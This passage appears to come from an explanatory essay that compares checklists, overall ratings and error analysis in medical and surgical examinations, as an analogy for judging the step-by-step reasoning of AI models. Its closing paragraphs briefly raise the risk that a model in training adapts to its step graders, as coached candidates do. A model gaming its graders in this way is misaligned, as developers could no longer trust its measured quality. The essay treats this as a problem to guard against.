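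A time limit on an automatic prover is a poor substitute for these judgements. Another teaching system gave a prover called Otter a few seconds to verify each step a student entered, to stop students from taking large steps. Otter quickly verified some steps that looked large and ran out of time on others that looked trivial. When Otter failed to verify a step, the system couldn't tell the student whether the step was too large, lacked a justification or was wrong.

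## Do detailed checklists or overall ratings judge human skill better?

Task analysts and tutors usually choose one step size. Medical examiners have often scored the same performance both item by item and as a whole, so the two methods can be compared directly.

Many of these comparisons come from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools have used since the 1970s. Candidates move through timed stations, each with its own task, such as finding out why an actor playing a patient has knee pain. In *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, Khan, Khan and Cho describe an OSCE at a Saudi medical college, where 93 students went through ten six-minute stations. Examiners ticked off items on a checklist as they watched, then rated the whole performance from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). Some examinations use only one of these scores,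 and some replace the single rating with several broad ones, for qualities such as efficiency.

An overall rating resembles reading a whole solution as one block and giving it one verdict. It is not outcome supervision, because the examiner watches how the candidate works.

### Surgeons scored both ways

Regehr and colleagues (1998) had 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, perform eight 15-minute simulated operations. Two surgeons marked each operation. One filled in a checklist for the task and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating.

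The researchers measured consistency between stations with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the stations rank people in much the same order. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for the overall ratings given alone and 0.89 for those given after a checklist. A standard formula converts this gap into examination time. With m times as many similar stations, a reliability of α becomes

mα / (1 + (m − 1)α).

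If m is 1.5, 0.79 becomes 0.85. The checklists would therefore need 12 stations to match what the overall ratings achieved with eight.

Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the overall rating raised this to 71%. Surgeons who recognised a senior resident might have rated that person generously, but the pattern was very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. Filling in the checklist first did not make the overall rating significantly better.

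Overall ratings don't always have this advantage. In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) scored 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with a single rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable.

### Why experience can lower a checklist score

In 1999, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors. Each held 15-minute interviews with two actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

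The usual explanation is that experienced doctors soon suspect a diagnosis and ask only questions that would confirm or rule it out, while a checklist gives a mark for every listed question. A hypothetical checklist for chest pain has 20 items, five of which distinguish between the likely causes.

| | Student | Experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered, out of 20 | 17 | 9 |
| Decisive items covered, out of 5 | 2 | 5 |
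| Score if all items count equally | 85% | 45% |
| Score if decisive items count ten times as much | 54% | 83% |

The same checklist ranks the two people in opposite orders depending on how its items are weighted. The first score is flawed because it treats every item as equally important, not because it uses a checklist. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and colleagues describe a move from yes-or-no items towards key features and larger "chunked" items that can carry different weights.

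The three groups in the 1999 experiment did not differ significantly in how often their diagnoses were right, so it doesn't show that the experienced doctors were better at diagnosis, though two cases each is a weak test. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) later used videotaped interviews to study how experts' style differs, so that examinations could take it into account.

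Yes-or-no items can also hide poor work. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* repeats the criticism that a checklist can't distinguish a novice who does every step badly from an expert. Grading how well each step is done would help with this, but a doctor who sensibly skips a step would still lose marks.

### Where checklists held up

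A systematic review of studies up to February 2013 found 45 that used both checklists and overall ratings to assess health professionals in simulations. Its pooled results were more favorable to checklists than those of the early studies.

| | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |

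The last row comes from only a few studies, and a high figure there isn't necessarily good. An examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks for every quality on the rating scale, which makes the marks consistent without making them accurate.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.76. If both scores follow a bell curve, they would rank two randomly chosen candidates in opposite orders a little over a fifth of the time. Such disagreements matter little for a class average, but they can change whether a candidate near the pass mark passes.

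Later evidence also weakens the claim that checklists miss expertise. In a study of internal medicine residents in their first four years, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training at 13 of 27 stations. The ratings rose while the checklist scores didn't at only one station. However, none of these residents had practiced for as long as the family doctors in the 1999 experiment.

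Checklists do well when there is one right way to do the task. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports almost perfect agreement between raters (0.99) on a 22-item list for scrubbing and putting on a gown and gloves. The list also separated novices from more experienced people. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, which tested 45 physicians on heart scans, a checklist with five-point items was more reliable than the overall rating.

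Results are mixed for emergencies, which can unfold in several ways. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and overall ratings for 144 residents on an emergency care course, and concluded that the checklist was the weakest part of the assessment. But in *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, which used simulated pediatric emergencies, both scores had a rater reliability above 0.9. How good the checklist is and how well its users are trained probably matter as much as the type of task.

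A longer checklist isn't necessarily less accurate. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) had 57 emergency physicians score four videotaped stations, two with 20-item checklists and two with 40-item checklists. The longer lists contained the same 20 core items plus 20 less important ones. The physicians agreed with a panel's consensus on 85.6% of the core items when using the short lists and 84.5% when using the long ones, which was not a significant difference. An earlier study, however, found that actors who scored candidates while playing the patient became less accurate as the lists grew.

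This experiment added items instead of dividing them, so it doesn't test whether smaller steps are harder to judge. The item verdicts were 86% accurate, so a student who receives a 20-item list as feedback gets about three wrong verdicts. The mistakes tended to favour the student. If this bias affects everyone equally, it leaves the ranking unchanged but lets weak candidates pass.

### Counting errors in an operation

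A checklist records whether a candidate did what the examiners expected, while observational clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA) looks for anything that went wrong, usually in a full video of an operation. *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* (Tang and Cuschieri, 2020) describes how OCHRA grew out of methods that the nuclear and aviation industries use to predict human error.

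The analyst divides the operation into tasks and steps, then records each error, its type and the step where it occurred. Six of the ten error types concern the procedure, such as omitting a step or doing it out of order, and the other four concern execution, such as using too much force or working on the wrong object.

An error is consequential if it does harm or takes time to correct, as when a surgeon tears a small vessel and has to stop the bleeding. It is inconsequential if it does neither but could have under slightly different circumstances. For example, the tip of a hot instrument may drift out of view but touch nothing, which analysts still record as a near miss.

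Errors cluster in parts of an operation that Tang and Cuschieri call hazard zones. Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, analysed the errors that eight surgeons and trainees marked in nine videos of gallbladder removals. Three of the seven phases contained 95% of the 550 errors. Just over half were in the phase when the surgeon exposes the duct and artery to be cut. These counts aren't adjusted for the length of each phase, and longer phases allow more time for errors.

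Some types of error are also more likely to have consequences. Tang and Cuschieri review a laboratory study of 60 trainees in which omitted steps, steps in the wrong order and excessive force accounted for 92% of consequential errors but only 57% of inconsequential ones.

Watching only the hazard zones could save an analyst time, much as the stop rule in task analysis saves work on operations that rarely fail, but it can miss many errors. *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, a trial of two camera systems in rectal cancer surgery, recorded 1,377 errors in 77 operations. Half occurred during pelvic tasks, so an analyst watching only those tasks would have missed the other half.

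### Do two observers see the same errors?

Two observers can each count ten errors in an operation and have none in common. *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* (Boal, Reali and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement as the number of matching errors divided by all the errors that either observer marked. If each observer marks ten errors and five match, the agreement is 5/15, or 33%.

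A consultant and a senior resident, both trained in the method, started with a median agreement of 35% on 11 videos. After sessions to align their standards, their median agreement on the same videos was 90%, though some of the improvement may come from having discussed those particular errors. Most of the early mismatches came from one observer missing an error, not from disagreement about it.

Some disagreements were real, though. A surgeon may pull tissue to the right tension and still cause a little bleeding. One observer would mark this as an error because the surgeon had to stop the bleeding, and another wouldn't because the technique was good. Labellers of written reasoning face a similar problem when a sensible attempt fails.

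In Humm and colleagues' study, trainee and consultant observers differed more in how they explained errors than in how many they found. Trainees mostly attributed burns to excessive force or a similar excess, while consultants mostly attributed them to the wrong direction. Consultants also reported most cases of wasted movement. The finding that the groups had similar counts is weaker because the researchers had excluded two trainees who together reported 357 of the original 907 errors.

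### Error counts against overall ratings

Three studies compared error counts with overall ratings of the same videos. Gorard, Boal and colleagues (2023), in *The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)*, studied beginners doing practice tasks with a surgical robot. Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, studied short videos of stitching in real operations. Boal and colleagues studied whole operations. In these comparisons, a negative correlation means that people who made more errors got lower ratings.

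| Study | Performances | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gorard and colleagues | 272 practice tasks by 20 beginners | −0.78 on a simulator, −0.82 on models |
| Boal and colleagues | 30 rectal cancer operations | −0.54 to −0.77 |
| Sirajudeen and colleagues | 54 stitching videos from 8 surgeons | −0.44 and −0.53 |

Checklists and overall ratings agree best on beginners, probably because beginners vary most in skill. Most of the surgeons in the stitching videos were highly skilled, so there was less variation for either method to measure.

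Observers also differed greatly in how small an error they counted. Sirajudeen and colleagues recorded about nine errors per minute of stitching, while Boal and colleagues recorded about one every four minutes, even though they included harmless clashes between instruments. The tasks were different, but a fortyfold gap must largely reflect what the observers chose to count, so an error count means little without knowing the threshold they used.

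In another study that Tang and Cuschieri review, two expert surgeons watched 32 bowel operations and passed or failed each surgeon. The median number of errors was 4 for experts, 10 for candidates who passed and 17 for those who failed. A model that used error counts and the division of operating time matched the assessors' verdict on candidates 84% of the time. The number of consequential errors didn't differ significantly between passes and fails, so the assessors must have been responding to more than visible damage. According to *Validation of observational clinical human reliability assessment OCHRA in laparoscopic colorectal surgery*, errors made while dissecting the bowel's main blood vessels were among the best predictors of the verdict.

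Patient outcomes would be a better test of both methods, but there is little evidence on them here. Boal and colleagues found a significant association between major errors and complications, but only three of the 538 errors they analysed were major. In 20 earlier rectal operations, the correlation between the number of errors and blood loss was 0.61.

### Which score for which purpose

Error analysis is clearly better than an overall rating for finding out what a trainee should practise. Trainees can't learn what to change from a rating of 3 out of 5, but they can from a record of repeated excessive force in one phase. However, error analysis is slow. Boal and colleagues' observers spent 181 hours on 110 hours of video, with a median of almost six hours per operation. Gorard and colleagues point out that the method can't give immediate feedback, while an overall rating can.

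Expert overall ratings are usually a better choice than checklists for ranking examinees. They take less time, so an examination can include more tasks, and they tend to be more consistent from one task to the next. But they depend heavily on the rater's expertise. Regehr and colleagues recommended them only for expert examiners, and a less expert examiner may need a checklist to know what to look for.

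Certification needs both checklists and overall ratings, because a good average can hide a dangerous mistake. When the American Board of Colon and Rectal Surgery made a technical examination mandatory in 2014, expert surgeons scored its 70 candidates with both. The organisers compared a pass rule that let strong stations make up for weak ones with a stricter rule that didn't. This is the same choice as between the mean and the minimum of step scores. Both the minimum and the stricter rule produce more false alarms as steps or stations are added. It is safer to reserve automatic failure for a few errors that examiners can identify reliably and that could seriously harm a patient.

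Khan and colleagues suggest basing pass-or-fail decisions on checklists at stations where the checklist score and overall rating agree poorly, and using overall ratings for borderline candidates. The two scores shared 35% to 86% of their variation, depending on the station. These data can't show that the suggestion is right, because a low figure doesn't show which score is wrong.

### Candidates who learn the list

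A candidate who knows what checklists usually include can earn marks by asking every standard question, whether or not the answers matter. Extra questions take time but lose no marks, so candidates have an incentive similar to the one behind step inflation. Coaches can also prepare candidates for overall ratings by teaching them to sound confident and organised. None of these comparisons measured how much coaching raises either score.

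Using a good checklist can also improve the work itself. Tang and Cuschieri's review includes a study of 24 trainees who removed gallbladders with and without a checklist that they went through themselves during the operation. With the checklist, the median number of errors fell from 3.84 to 1.51, and consequential errors fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The evidence is convincing because the researchers counted errors in the operation rather than ticks on the list. A developer who trains a policy on step verdicts also needs a separate measure, such as expert verdicts on whole solutions that are never used in the reward.

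Coaching is likely to be a bigger problem for models than for medical students, because a student sits a few exams and rarely sees the marking, while a model in training may receive thousands of judgments and adjust to each one.

The argument for forgiving skipped items applies less well to model reasoning. An examiner can let an experienced doctor skip a question because the exam tests the doctor's skill, and the diagnosis can be checked separately. A reader deciding whether to trust a model's proof has only the written steps as evidence. Even if a capable model is right to skip a step, the reader can't check what it left out.
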